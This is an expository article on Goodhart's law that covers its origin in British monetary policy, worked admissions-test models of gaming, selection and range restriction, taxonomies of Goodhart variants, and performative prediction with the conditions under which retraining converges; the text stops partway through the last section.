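# Goodhart's law for predictors: what happens when a statistical relation is used to make decisions

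## From observing a relation to acting on it

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relation tends to break down once people use it to control events. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist then at the Bank of England, who formulated it in 1975 with the money supply in mind. The same problem arises wherever an institution uses a statistic to decide whom to admit, hire, pay or treat.

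Suppose a university finds in its records that students who took an optional statistics course at school earn better marks in their first year, so it begins to favour applicants who took the course. Within a few years, schools and applicants know this. Many more applicants take the course, often in its least demanding version, and it no longer helps the admissions office much in predicting who will do well, even though the relation in the old records was real and the university calculated it correctly.

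The course is a *predictor*, a measured feature that the university uses to estimate an *outcome* it cannot see yet, here first-year marks. The *decision rule* is the formula or habit that turns predictors into decisions, here a bonus for applicants who took the course. *Predictive validity* is how closely the predictor tracks the outcome in a given population. Researchers usually state it as a correlation, which is 0 where there is no straight-line relation and 1 where the two move in perfect step. The same course can have high validity among one year's applicants and low validity among another's. *Gaming* means raising the predictor without raising the outcome. An applicant who takes the course and learns statistics that help at university is not gaming, even if the bonus was the only motive.

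### The British money equations

Goodhart told a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." His paper, which he reprinted in 1984 as *Problems of Monetary Management*, looked back on a change the British authorities had made to monetary policy in 1971.

The regularity in question concerned the demand for money. Economists at the Bank had fitted equations that predicted the stock of money from national income, prices, interest rates and the previous quarter's stock, which they included because people adjust their holdings gradually. One of these economists concluded in 1972 that the equations explained the past well enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". Until 1971, the authorities had put ceilings on bank lending, and the large clearing banks had fixed their interest rates as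 a cartel. A reform called Competition and Credit Control then ended both practices. The authorities now meant to manage credit largely through interest rates, so an equation linking money to interest rates became a guide for their decisions.

The relation was a poor guide to policy. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank research paper, Hacche fitted the equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. Broad money (M3), which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew faster than forecast in nine of the ten. In eight of those nine, the miss was more than twice the equation's standard error, the typical size of its errors over the fitted period. For companies' holdings of broad money, the miss in the third quarter of 1973 was over 11%, more than five times the standard error. Narrow money (M1) stayed much closer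 to its forecast, with only two significant misses.

Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, blamed a variable missing from the equations, the gap between banks' lending and deposit rates. The cartel had held that gap constant throughout the period of the data, so the data contained no evidence of its effect. Once the banks had to compete, they bid up deposit rates while keeping loans cheap. The gap narrowed, and at times in 1972 and 1973 it turned negative, so a company could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money at another. Goodhart thought much of the growth in M3 was artificial and meant little for the real economy. The authorities themselves narrowed the gap further by calling on banks to place special deposits with the Bank of England.

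The Bank had reassured the Treasury on nearly this point. Goodhart and a colleague, Andrew Crockett, had found that imposing lending ceilings had no significant effect on M3. In a paper to the Treasury, the Bank reasoned that removing the ceilings should therefore have no effect either. Goodhart later remarked that this might have held if the cartel had stayed.

In the original case, the banks were seeking market share under new rules, not padding a number to look good, and the relation had depended on the old rules. In *Goodhart's law*, a short retrospective reposted online in 2018, Goodhart allowed that the oil shock, the property boom and the jump in inflation would have loosened the relation somewhat anyway. But it seemed remarkable that, across several countries, the breakdown looked worst for whichever measure of money the authorities had chosen as their target. Goodhart called the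 famous sentence a throwaway line and fairly described its basis as "limited empirical observation".

### Strathern, Campbell and Lucas

Most people know a different wording of the law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote this in a 1997 article on audit in British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following Keith Hoskin, who had written on accountability a year earlier.

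The popular version is easier to remember, but it mentions only a measure, whereas Goodhart's sentence was about a regularity, which connects two quantities. The M3 figures remained accurate throughout, but M3's relation to incomes and interest rates broke down. "Target" is also narrower than "control purposes". A doctor who treats patients according to a risk score is using a regularity for control, although no patient is trying to reach a particular score. Strathern's next sentence is closer to Goodhart's than the slogan is. She writes that the more everyone expects an upper second in their degree, the less well that result distinguishes one student from another.

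The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view by studying social programmes. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976; reprinted 2011), a version of which he presented in May 1974, before Goodhart's conference, states two "pessimistic laws". The more people use a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second law goes beyond Goodhart's sentence, which covers only damage to the statistic. In Texarkana, contractors who gave disadvantaged children extra teaching were paid according to the children's gains in test scores, and they taught the answers to items on the final test. This made the scores meaningless and deprived the children of the teaching they were supposed to receive. Campbell thought achievement tests might be valuable indicators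 where teachers aim at general competence, but added in a parenthesis that similar biases surround objective tests used "as entrance examinations". He described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. The most suggestive example is from Chicago, where people distrusted the vote count, which decided who got jobs and money, despite its many safeguards, but trusted the census, which had few safeguards and little political use.

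Robert Lucas, an American economist, gave a reason in a 1976 paper. The equations in a large economic model summarise how households and firms make decisions, and those decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. When policy changes, so do the decisions and the equations. The usual example is the historical tendency of high inflation to accompany low unemployment. If a central bank permanently raises inflation to keep unemployment down, firms will come to expect the inflation and revise their hiring accordingly. Lucas also proposed a remedy, which is to model things that policy does not change, such as preferences, technology and limits on resources, and predict from them how people will behave under the new policy. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of this critique but is somewhat broader, because authorities that have set a target may also change their own conduct,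 or ignore manipulation, in order to claim success.

### Seeing a value and setting it

A barometer falls before rain, so a low reading is good reason to expect rain. The reading is informative because air pressure moves the needle and also affects the weather. If someone opens the case and pushes the needle down, the same low reading is no longer a reason to expect rain, because the needle's position no longer depends on the pressure, and moving it does not change the weather.

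If x is the barometer reading and y is the rainfall, weather records give the average of y on days when x happened to be low, E(y | x is low). Anyone who plans to act on x needs the average of y when somebody makes x low, E(y | set x low). The first quantity differs greatly from average rainfall, while the second equals it, because moving the needle doesn't affect the weather. A correlation summarises the first quantity. To use it to draw a conclusion about the second, we also need to know that x itself affects y and that the two don't merely share a cause.

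*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, an online essay, defines a Goodhart failure as changing one variable and expecting a correlated one to follow as it did before. That fits a ministry which makes every school teach the statistics course in the hope of better university marks. It fits the admissions office less well, because the office only reads applications and chooses among them. The office's inference is still less safe than it looks, because applicants change the variable themselves, out of the university's sight. An applicant who took the course for the bonus has the same line on the form as one who took it out of interest.

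Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model a prediction rule that is learned from clean data and then applied to people who can alter their features at a cost. They find that if the cost rises with the square of the alteration, the resulting bias is proportional to the sum of the squared weights in the rule. For example, suppose a rule with one feature awards b points per unit of x, and raising x by m costs a person (c/2)m² without changing the outcome. The person maximizes bm − (c/2)m² by choosing m = b/c, which makes the prediction too high by b × b/c = b²/c. Doubling the weight therefore quadruples the overprediction, because the weight determines both how much people alter the feature and how much each unit of alteration raises the prediction.

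### Relations that survive interference

Some relations hold up when people act on them. Three decades before Goodhart's paper, Trygve Haavelmo called this property autonomy in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), taking the term and many of the ideas from Ragnar Frisch. In Haavelmo's example, speed tests on a flat, dry road yield an accurate relation between the position of a car's gas pedal and its top speed. A driver can use this relation to hold a given speed, but it explains nothing about the engine and may fail as soon as the road or any working part of the car changes. It therefore has very little autonomy. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a high degree of autonomy because they still hold when the road or the car changes.

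Formally, a relation is more autonomous the larger the share of the economy's conceivable structures in which it holds. A relation derived by combining several others can never be more autonomous than they are, and is usually less so.

Haavelmo also gives an example of a relation with low autonomy that is a misleading guide to policy. In the model, prices rise when banks lend more to firms than savers deposit, and a higher interest rate discourages borrowing and encourages saving. A high rate therefore holds prices down. Suppose that for some years banks raise the rate when lending exceeds deposits, to protect their liquidity, and lower it when lending falls short. If G is the excess of lending over deposits, prices change at the rate kG and the interest rate at the rate cG, where k and c are positive constants, so the change in prices always equals k/c times the change in the interest rate.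 Anyone who studies those years will find interest rates and prices rising and falling together, and could easily infer that raising rates raises prices. But if the banks abandoned their habit and set a high rate in order to raise prices, the high rate would hold prices down.

Haavelmo argues that no formal method can separate autonomous relations from the rest, and that an equation of the same form may be autonomous in one model but not in another. A long record of stability doesn't prove autonomy either, because a relation can last for years only because nothing has disturbed it. Haavelmo distinguishes the influence a factor could have from the influence it had in a particular set of data, which may be zero even when the potential influence is large. For example, the gap between British lending and deposit rates before 1971 could have greatly changed broad money, but the gap had never changed.

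One contribution to the discussions in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* suggests that what carries over from the old regime to the new may be some underlying parameter "rather than e.g. the expected value of y for given x". This is a problem for prediction, because the expected outcome for a given predictor is exactly what an admissions formula or a risk score estimates. In the university's case, the link between knowing statistics and doing well in the first year would probably survive many changes of admissions policy. But the link the university can observe is between listing the course on the application form and doing well, and it held only while applicants had no special reason to list the course.

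### What models, experiments and records can establish

The squared-weights result above depends on the model's assumption about how the cost of manipulation rises. Hennessy and Goodhart report that the standard statistical penalties on large weights are inappropriate when cost depends on the percentage by which people alter a feature rather than the absolute amount. Finding out whether applicants or borrowers face either kind of cost requires data.

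Controlled experiments can isolate a cause. A researcher can tell one randomly chosen group how a rule scores them and not tell another, and any systematic difference in what the two groups then do comes from that knowledge. Such experiments usually involve small stakes and an artificial task. Economists could seldom run them on a national economy, and Hoover and Juselius, in *Experiments, Passive Observation and Scenario Analysis*, treat the analogy with experiments as essential to Haavelmo's method for working without them. A speaker in the same *Study week* discussions concluded that anyone who builds a model without experiments should state the observed regularities on which it rests and treat them as the limits of its validity.

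Records of real systems, by contrast, show how large the change was when money, jobs or places were at stake, but several causes usually act at once. The ten quarters Hacche studied included the end of the cartel, the end of the lending ceilings, a government push for growth and an oil shock. Hacche could measure with some precision how far broad money had exceeded the equations' predictions. Adding the interest rate on certificates of deposit, for which the banks had only recently begun to compete, made the surge easier to explain, which supports the account based on competition. But this result does not show how much of the gap would have opened if the cartel had stayed in place.

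## Four ways in which use changes a predictor

The statistics course may stop predicting first-year marks because applicants are gaming the rule, because they have really improved, because the university now observes a different group of people, or because its own decisions affect the marks. Each cause calls for a different repair, and some can occur even if applicants know nothing about the rule.

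Gaming is easy to find in hiring. Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Evaluation*, mention candidates who describe their accomplishments in words a screening algorithm is likely to favour, and candidates who collect "fluff" credentials. Students can similarly raise their grades by choosing easier courses. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *What Does A Grade Mean?*, conclude that an exact adjustment for difficulty would remove the direct incentive to do this, but ordinary letter grades do not distinguish a hard course from a harsh grader.

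Real improvement raises the predictor and the outcome together. Studying the material for an admission test raises a student's score and leaves them better prepared, whereas practising test-taking tricks raises only the score, which is gaming. Whether an activity counts as improvement or gaming depends on the outcome. Staff at some American law schools arrange golf lessons for students who hope to work at elite firms. If the outcome is legal skill, the lessons are gaming, though gaming in this sense need not be dishonest. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the lessons may also be a way of resisting an unjust criterion, since a firm that likes golfers may really be looking for people of a certain class.

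Selection changes the data without changing anyone's behaviour. An employer who hires based on a test sees job performance only for the people who did well on it, and they are not typical of the applicants.

Finally, a decision can change the outcome. If a university puts its highest-scoring entrants into an honours programme with smaller classes, the smaller classes may raise their marks, and the entrance score will then look like a better predictor than it was.

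### When a score starts to pay

A simple model shows which kind of gaming does damage. A university cares about ability *a*, which has mean 0 and variance 1 among its applicants. When it decides whom to admit, it observes only a test score x = a + e, where *e* is luck on the day, with mean 0, variance 1 and no relation to ability.

The scores have variance 2, and their covariance with ability is 1, so the straight line that best predicts ability from the score has a slope of 1/2. Each extra point of score raises predicted ability by only half a point because, on average, half of any difference between two scores is luck. The correlation between score and ability is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The mean squared error of the prediction is 0.5, compared with 1 for predicting the average for everybody.

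Now the university starts paying applicants according to the formula, perhaps through scholarships, so that each point earns w = 0.5. An applicant can inflate the score by *m* points at a cost of m²/(2g), without any effect on ability. The applicant's *gaming ability*, *g*, is high for people who can inflate their scores cheaply, for example because their parents pay for a coach. As in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, the applicant inflates the score until the cost of another point, m/g, equals the reward w, so m = wg.

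Suppose first that everyone has g = 5. Every applicant inflates their score by 2.5 points, and the formula's predictions are all 1.25 too high. The mean squared error rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 1.25² ≈ 2.06. But since all the scores have risen by the same amount, the ranking of applicants, the correlation and the slope don't change. The university only has to subtract 1.25 from the formula's intercept to bring the error back to 0.5.

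The university has then lost nothing, but each applicant is worse off by 2.5²/10 = 0.625 because of inflation that no longer gives anyone an advantage. If one applicant stopped, they would avoid this loss but incur a larger one of 1.25.

If gaming ability differs, so that half the applicants have *g* = 3 and half have *g* = 7 regardless of their ability or luck, *g* still has a mean of 5 but now has a variance of 4. Half the applicants inflate their scores by 1.5 points and half by 3.5. The average inflation is still 2.5 points, so the same change to the intercept removes the average overprediction. But two applicants with different *g* who would have had the same score are now 2 points apart, and the formula predicts that their abilities differ by 1 point when on average they are equal.

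The variance of the inflation is 0.5² × 4 = 1, which raises the variance of the scores from 2 to 3. Their covariance with ability is still 1, so the correct slope falls to 1/3. If the university corrects the intercept but keeps the old slope, its error is a quarter of the combined variance of ability, luck and inflation, or 0.75.

| | Nobody inflates | Everyone has g = 5 | Half have g = 3, half g = 7 |
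|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of scores | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Correlation with ability | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Correct slope | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Error of the original formula | 0.50 | 2.06 | 2.31 |
| Error with the intercept corrected | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Lowest error of any straight line on these scores | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Gaming destroys information only when people differ in their ability to game. The average rise in scores is therefore a bad measure of the damage. It is 2.5 points whether or not gaming ability differs, and if everyone had a gaming ability of g = 50, it would be 25 points without lasting harm to the predictions.

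*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) splits the error into the part that remains even with the best line for the data and the part that comes from using a different line. With unequal gaming, 0.67 of the 0.75 error would remain with any straight line, and the other 0.08 comes from the outdated slope. Gaming has added 0.25 to the error, and about two thirds of that is lost information. The university could remove the other third by lowering the slope to 1/3 if applicants went on inflating as before, but a lower slope would also change how much they inflate.

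### Muddled information

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives the general result. People in its model differ in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability. As the incentive to take a higher action grows, either because more is at stake or because the action is easier to manipulate, the actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. In Spence's older signalling model, where people differ only in ability and abler people find the signal easier to send, an observer can still work out each person's ability exactly.

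The university's scores show the same muddling. Before the university rewarded high scores, they were uncorrelated with gaming ability. With unequal gaming, their correlation is 0.58 with both gaming ability and academic ability, so the test now measures the two equally well.

*Muddled Information* also shows that letting more observers see people's actions can make the information worse for the existing observers. If a second university starts paying 0.5 per point for the same test, applicants face a total reward of 1 per point and inflate by *g* instead of g/2. The variance of the inflation rises to 4, and the correlation between score and ability falls to 0.41. The first university's old slope now has an error of 1.5, even with a corrected intercept, so the university would do better to ignore the scores.

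The university model is close to the one in Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, where the observed action is the natural action plus an amount proportional to gaming ability and to the weight in the rule. They credit Prendergast and Topel (1996) with the framework and trace its linear form to several earlier signalling models. Frankel and Kartik's model does not include luck, so if everyone had the same gaming ability, the observed action would reveal the natural action perfectly, whatever the weight.

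One limitation is that the university here rewards each point, whereas many admissions offices fill a fixed number of places from the top down. This difference matters when someone makes the test harder to game. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, find that where scores set prices, such as wages or loan terms, making a measure partly harder to game can increase gaming. This happens when gameable variation dominates the measure, because the market's trust in the measure then grows faster than the measure's exposure to gaming shrinks. Where scores only determine rank and the number of places is fixed, they find that average gaming always falls.

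### When the extra points carry information

We have so far assumed that gaming ability is unrelated to academic ability, which may be unrealistic. Frankel and Kartik expect the two to be positively correlated in school testing, because better-off families can provide both good schooling and test preparation. They find the opposite plausible among online sellers, because a seller unscrupulous enough to buy fake reviews may also skimp on product quality.

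If the correlation between gaming ability and academic ability is 0.5, and the rest of the model stays the same, the covariance of score and ability rises to 1.5 and the variance of the scores to 4. The correlation between score and ability is then 0.75, up from 0.71 before anyone inflated their score. Inflation still adds nothing to ability, but the people who inflate most tend to be abler, so inflation helps predict ability. In this example, gaming improves the predictor once the correlation between the two abilities exceeds about 0.37. This could not happen in Frankel and Kartik's model without luck, because the score there starts as a perfect measure and can only get worse.

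Real improvement can make the score a better predictor. Suppose that students study instead of inflating their scores, and that studying adds the same number of points to a student's score and ability, again with a mean of 2.5, a variance of 1 and no relation to initial ability. The scores have the same average and the same variance of 3 as under unequal gaming, but the correct slope is now 2/3 instead of 1/3, and the correlation rises to 0.82. The old formula predicts 1.25 too little on average, whereas under gaming it predicted 1.25 too much. A university that sees average scores rise by 2.5 points therefore can't tell from the average and spread whether students gamed the test or improved, and has to wait for the first-year marks to find out.

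Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, made this comparison in Brazil. The government created a national exam, the ENEM, in 1998 to provide information about high school quality. It redesigned the exam in 2009 so that universities could use it for admissions. The federal universities, which are among the country's most selective, adopted it at different times between 2009 and 2017. Many students took the exam either way, so similar students took the same test with little at stake in some states and years and a place at a top university at stake in others. The researchers compared the changes in states whose universities adopted the exam with the changes elsewhere.

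When the stakes rose, the gap in average scores between private and public high schools widened by roughly 10% because private school students did better, as critics of test preparation would expect. But the correlations between scores and later persistence and graduation at university also rose, by roughly 10–30% depending on the outcome. The results for earnings were inconclusive because the students were too early in their careers.

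This is good evidence that raising the stakes doesn't always damage a predictor. It measures what later happened to the students, whereas much of the research on high-stakes testing compares one test with another. It is less clear why the scores became more informative. Private school students improved across a wide range of skills in the school and college curricula, and they tended to improve most on the skills that best predict college outcomes. This could reflect real learning, but it could also mean that the students who prepared hardest were already more diligent. Reyes and colleagues suggest that what economists call gaming ability may include such traits. Either way, the result probably depends on the exam. Preparing for 180 questions and an essay on school subjects is more likely to involve useful work than rewording a résumé. As the scores became more informative, the advantage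 of richer students also grew.

### Range restriction

A correlation can also fall when nobody has done anything to change their score. If ability and luck are both normally distributed in the original test, x = a + e, and the university admits the top 10% of applicants by score, the cutoff is 1.81. The variance of scores is only 0.34 among admitted applicants, compared with 2 among all applicants.

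At any given score, admitted students have the same average ability as before, and the same spread around it. The slope and the variance of the prediction error are therefore both still 0.5. But the variance of the scores is now only 0.34, so they explain a variance of only 0.5² × 0.34 = 0.085 in ability, and 0.5 remains unexplained because of luck. The correlation is √(0.085/0.585), or 0.38. Statisticians call this fall from 0.71 to 0.38 *range restriction*.

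The test still has a correlation of 0.71 among applicants, the group the university uses it on, but a university that checks the test only on its own students could easily conclude that it is half as good as it had thought, and drop it. The university can calculate the correlation among applicants without knowing how the rejected ones would have done, provided that the same straight line and the same spread around it hold for them. It takes the slope and the error from its own students and the variance of scores from all applicants. The score then explains 0.5² × 2 = 0.5 of the variance in ability and leaves 0.5 unexplained, which gives a correlation of √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

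### Selection on what the analyst cannot see

Selecting on the score alone doesn't change the slope, because it keeps or removes everyone with a given score. Applicants who scored 2.5 all get in, and their average ability is 1.25, as it was before. If the university also uses something else to decide, only some of the people with a given score get in, and their average ability may differ from the average for everyone with that score.

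Suppose the university also interviews applicants. The interviewers' impression is t = a + f, where *f* is separate luck with variance 1, so an interview is as informative as the test. The university admits the 10% of applicants with the highest x + t. Years later, an analyst studies how well the test predicted performance, using a file with the test scores and outcomes but not the interview results.

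In this file, the slope is 0.22 and the correlation is 0.29. Applicants with modest scores got in only if they interviewed very well, which is a sign of ability, while applicants with excellent scores could get in with a more ordinary interview. So the low scorers in the file are abler than their scores suggest, which flattens the line. The better the interviewers judge ability, the less useful the test appears. If they judged it perfectly and the university still added their verdict to the score, the slope would be almost zero.

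An analyst who has the interview results can avoid the problem by including them. The best formula gives the score and the interview a weight of 1/3 each, and it is the same among the admitted students as among all applicants. But admissions officers and hiring managers often act on impressions they don't write down. A correction for range restriction does not help then, because it assumes that the slope among the people selected is also the slope among all applicants.

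This makes gaming harder to diagnose from an institution's own records. A lower correlation with an unchanged slope suggests that the range of scores has narrowed. A lower slope could mean that people differ in how much they game, or that the institution has begun to select on something missing from the data.

### When the decision changes the outcome

Now suppose the university admits everyone but gives students with above-average scores a place in an honours programme, which raises their later performance by half a point. The best slope for predicting performance from the score rises from 0.5 to 0.64. If the university instead gives students with below-average scores extra teaching that raises their performance by half a point, the slope falls to 0.36. In both cases, the test measures the ability students arrived with just as well as before. This second effect can be larger in medicine,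 because a doctor who acts on a high risk score may prevent the event it predicted.

Reyes and colleagues had to consider whether the ENEM might have become more predictive only because universities had started to use it. A student with a higher score could enter a different programme, and the programme could affect the chance of graduating. But the correlations also rose among students on the same programmes, which suggests that the change came from the scores themselves. Programmes that admit on the exam tend to contain students with similar scores, and this range restriction should have weakened the correlations.

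### Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, instead divide the subject into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but can see only an imperfect measure of it, and who accepts everything that scores above a cutoff. This selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal variants. The causal variant also requires the regulator to intervene, and the adversarial variant requires somebody else with different goals.

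*Regressional* Goodhart means that anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects on its noise. The top tenth of applicants in the model have an average score of 2.48 but an average ability of only 1.24, because luck helped raise their scores. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, and Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, describes it as the most benign of the four. It misleads only people who take the scores at face value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends that they "just use Bayes", which means combining the score with what one knows about the whole population. The formula with a slope of 0.5 already does this, and it predicts an average ability of 1.24 for the admitted group.

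*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online reply, argues that the regressional variant isn't Goodhart's law at all, because the measure was imperfect before anyone used it and is no worse at the top of the range. For a predictor with a well-fitted formula, this objection seems right. The reply mentions range restriction only in passing, as a technical exception. But range restriction is a serious problem for an institution that learns from its own records, because it affects what the institution can find out afterwards. The four variants, by contrast, mainly concern how good the chosen options turn out to be.

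*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection leads to values so unusual that the old relation no longer holds. Sometimes the formula was an approximation that worked only in the middle of the range, and sometimes a different process operates at the extremes. For example, an instrument may read too low in winds faster than it was designed for. In hiring, an employer might fit a straight line to applicants with up to ten years' experience and then use it for an applicant with thirty.

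The distribution of the noise also affects what happens among the highest scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from nearly the same assumption as the university model, that the measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancies are normally distributed, the effect is very weak. But if extreme discrepancies are sufficiently more common than extreme values of the goal, the correlation between measure and goal becomes negative among the top values. For example, if an exam board's marking errors are rare but enormous, the highest scores will mostly result from those errors. This variant fits none of the four routes, because it requires neither a response from applicants nor a change in the outcome. Gaming can still cause it by pushing scores beyond the range in the old records.

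*Causal* Goodhart comes closest to describing decisions that change the outcome. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and then builds so many that they change the wind. The honours programme is similar, but it acts directly on the goal. In the three cases that they diagram, the regulator acts on the measure, on a cause shared by the measure and the goal, or on a link between the two.

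Acting on a shared cause can weaken a predictor while making people better off. In another of their examples, a teacher trains students in general test-taking skills, and the correlation between two tests falls because the students now differ less in a skill that affects both scores. In the university model, if good teaching for the weakest pupils halved the variance of ability, the correlation between score and ability would fall from 0.71 to 0.58, as it did under unequal gaming. Real improvement can raise or lower predictive validity, depending on who improves.

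*Adversarial* Goodhart includes gaming, which most closely matches what Manheim and Garrabrant call a normal cobra effect, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The regulator rewards a measure, and somebody raises it through a cause that the regulator overlooked or that had always been constant. In the model, the full equation for the score is x = a + e + wg. While the university did not reward scores, w was 0, so old data could not have revealed the last term. The gap between British banks' lending and deposit rates was hidden in the data from before 1971 for the same reason. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* has a separate category for relations that would have held without one's own intervention, but adds that, strictly speaking, the causal diagram must have been incomplete from the start.

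The word "adversarial" can be misleading, since applicants who inflate their scores may not want the university to fail. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* also objects that the category is too broad, because it includes people who leave the measure unchanged and only choose what the regulator sees. For example, a school that may nominate ten pupils for a scholarship could pick those whose test scores are high relative to their classwork. No pupil's score changes, but the nominees' scores now overstate their ability. Of the four routes, this is selection on something the analyst cannot see, except that here the school does the selecting.

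Manheim and Garrabrant set out to classify failures, so their four variants do not include real improvement that strengthens a predictor, as in Brazil. An institution whose scores rise cannot assume that the rise reflects a failure.

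## What repeated retraining converges to

If the university lowered the weight in its formula from 1/2 to 1/3, the formula would fit the scores that applicants inflated under the old weight. But each point counts for less at the lower weight, so applicants would inflate their scores less, and the best-fitting weight would change again. *Retraining* means refitting the rule to data gathered while the previous version was in use, then deploying the new version. If the university retrains every year, its formula may converge or keep changing, and even if it converges, it may be less accurate than the original formula was before anyone used it.

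*Performativity* is the effect of a deployed prediction on the data it is meant to predict. Gaming is one case, but performativity can occur without it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation service that sends drivers leaving a concert down the fastest road until it is jammed. The paper concludes that performativity is more than a repackaging of Goodhart's law. This is true of Strathern's wording of the law, which the paper quotes, but Goodhart's own sentence about regularities and control describes the jammed road quite well.

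### A forecast that allows for its own effect

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because a forecast with enough authority changes the events it forecasts. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in work on prices, and Herbert Simon replied in work on elections (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, 2023).

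Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast ŷ of a candidate's share of the vote, and the candidate then receives a share R(ŷ). The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. The actual share can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so if R is continuous, at least one forecast from 0 to 1 will come true if the pollster publishes it.

For example, if some voters like to back a winner, the response might be R(ŷ) = 0.3 + 0.5ŷ. A forecast of 50% then produces a result of 55%, but a forecast of 60% produces 60%. If the same election were held repeatedly, a pollster who did not know R could still find the 60% forecast by publishing each result as the next forecast. Starting from 50%, the forecasts would be 55%, 57.5%, 58.75% and so on, approaching 60%. A university that refits its admissions formula every year follows the same procedure, since admissions rounds, unlike elections, more or less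 repeat.

The 1954 argument concerned one public number. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a modern prediction rule makes a separate prediction for each person, that people may change the data the rule uses about them as well as their outcomes, and that the rule may be unable to predict perfectly even if nobody responds. A formula can be in balance with the behaviour it causes and still make large errors, unlike the pollster's 60%, which is exactly right.

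### Stable and optimal rules

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended the idea to such rules. Let θ stand for the numbers that define a rule, such as the slope and intercept of the university's formula. D(θ) is the distribution of predictors and outcomes while that rule is in use, and the loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the rule's error on a person with data z, for instance the squared error. Their term for retraining is *repeated risk minimization*:

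θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θₜ).

A *stable rule* is one that retraining leaves unchanged, because no other rule fits the data produced by the stable rule better. An *optimal rule* has the lowest average loss when each rule θ is evaluated on D(θ), the data that rule produces.

The stable and optimal rules can differ even in a simple case, adapted here from a coin-tossing example in Perdomo and colleagues. Half of a school's pupils did well in an earlier test. Without any predictions, 70% of them would pass the final exam, and 30% of the others would. The school predicts a pass rate of 0.5 + θ for the first group and 0.5 − θ for the second, and its predictions encourage or discourage pupils enough to move the true rates a further 0.2θ away from 0.5. The stable rule has θ = 0.25, because its predictions of 75% and 25% then match the true rates. Its mean squared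 error is 0.1875. The optimal rule has θ = 1/3. It predicts about 83% and 17%, when the true rates are about 77% and 23%, and its error is 0.1833. Its exaggerated predictions move the true rates further from 50%, which makes the results easier to predict. If the school kept retraining this rule, it would correct the exaggeration and θ would return to 0.25.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the terms "learning" and "steering" for these two ways of lowering the error, and retraining lowers it only by learning. The example also shows that we should not always want the optimal rule, since here it gains accuracy by discouraging the weaker pupils.

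Stability is much easier to check than optimality, because the school only has to refit its rule on current data and see whether the rule changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that to check optimality, it would have to know how pupils would respond to every other rule it could have used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable rules to echo chambers, because the data an institution sees under such a rule are always consistent with it, although a better rule may exist.

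### The condition for convergence

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable rule, from any starting point, if ε < γ/β. Here ε bounds how much the data distribution shifts when the rule changes, γ is the strong convexity of the loss, and β bounds how quickly the gradient of the loss changes.

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the population. If the rule changes by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift people's data to turn one into the other.
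- γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. A loss is *γ-strongly convex* if its gradient, the rate at which it changes with the rule, rises by at least γ for each unit that the rule moves away from the best fit.
- β measures how much each person's data can pull on the rule. A loss is *β-smooth* if shifting a person's data by one unit changes the gradient by at most β.

The proof compares two rules that lie a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most εd, so for any given rule, the average gradients on the two sets of data differ by at most βεd. The rule that best fits the second set has zero average gradient on that set, so its average gradient on the first set is at most βεd. By strong convexity, this rule must lie within βεd/γ of the best fit to the first set. One round of retraining therefore reduces the distance between the two rules from d to at most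 (εβ/γ)d.

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to the same stable rule from any starting point, and each round shrinks the distance to that rule. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth of its initial value. The institution's choice of loss determines whether the convexity and smoothness conditions hold, but ε depends on the population, and the institution usually doesn't know it.

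Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. Perdomo and colleagues show this with small examples in which a rule is a single number θ and everyone has the same outcome y.

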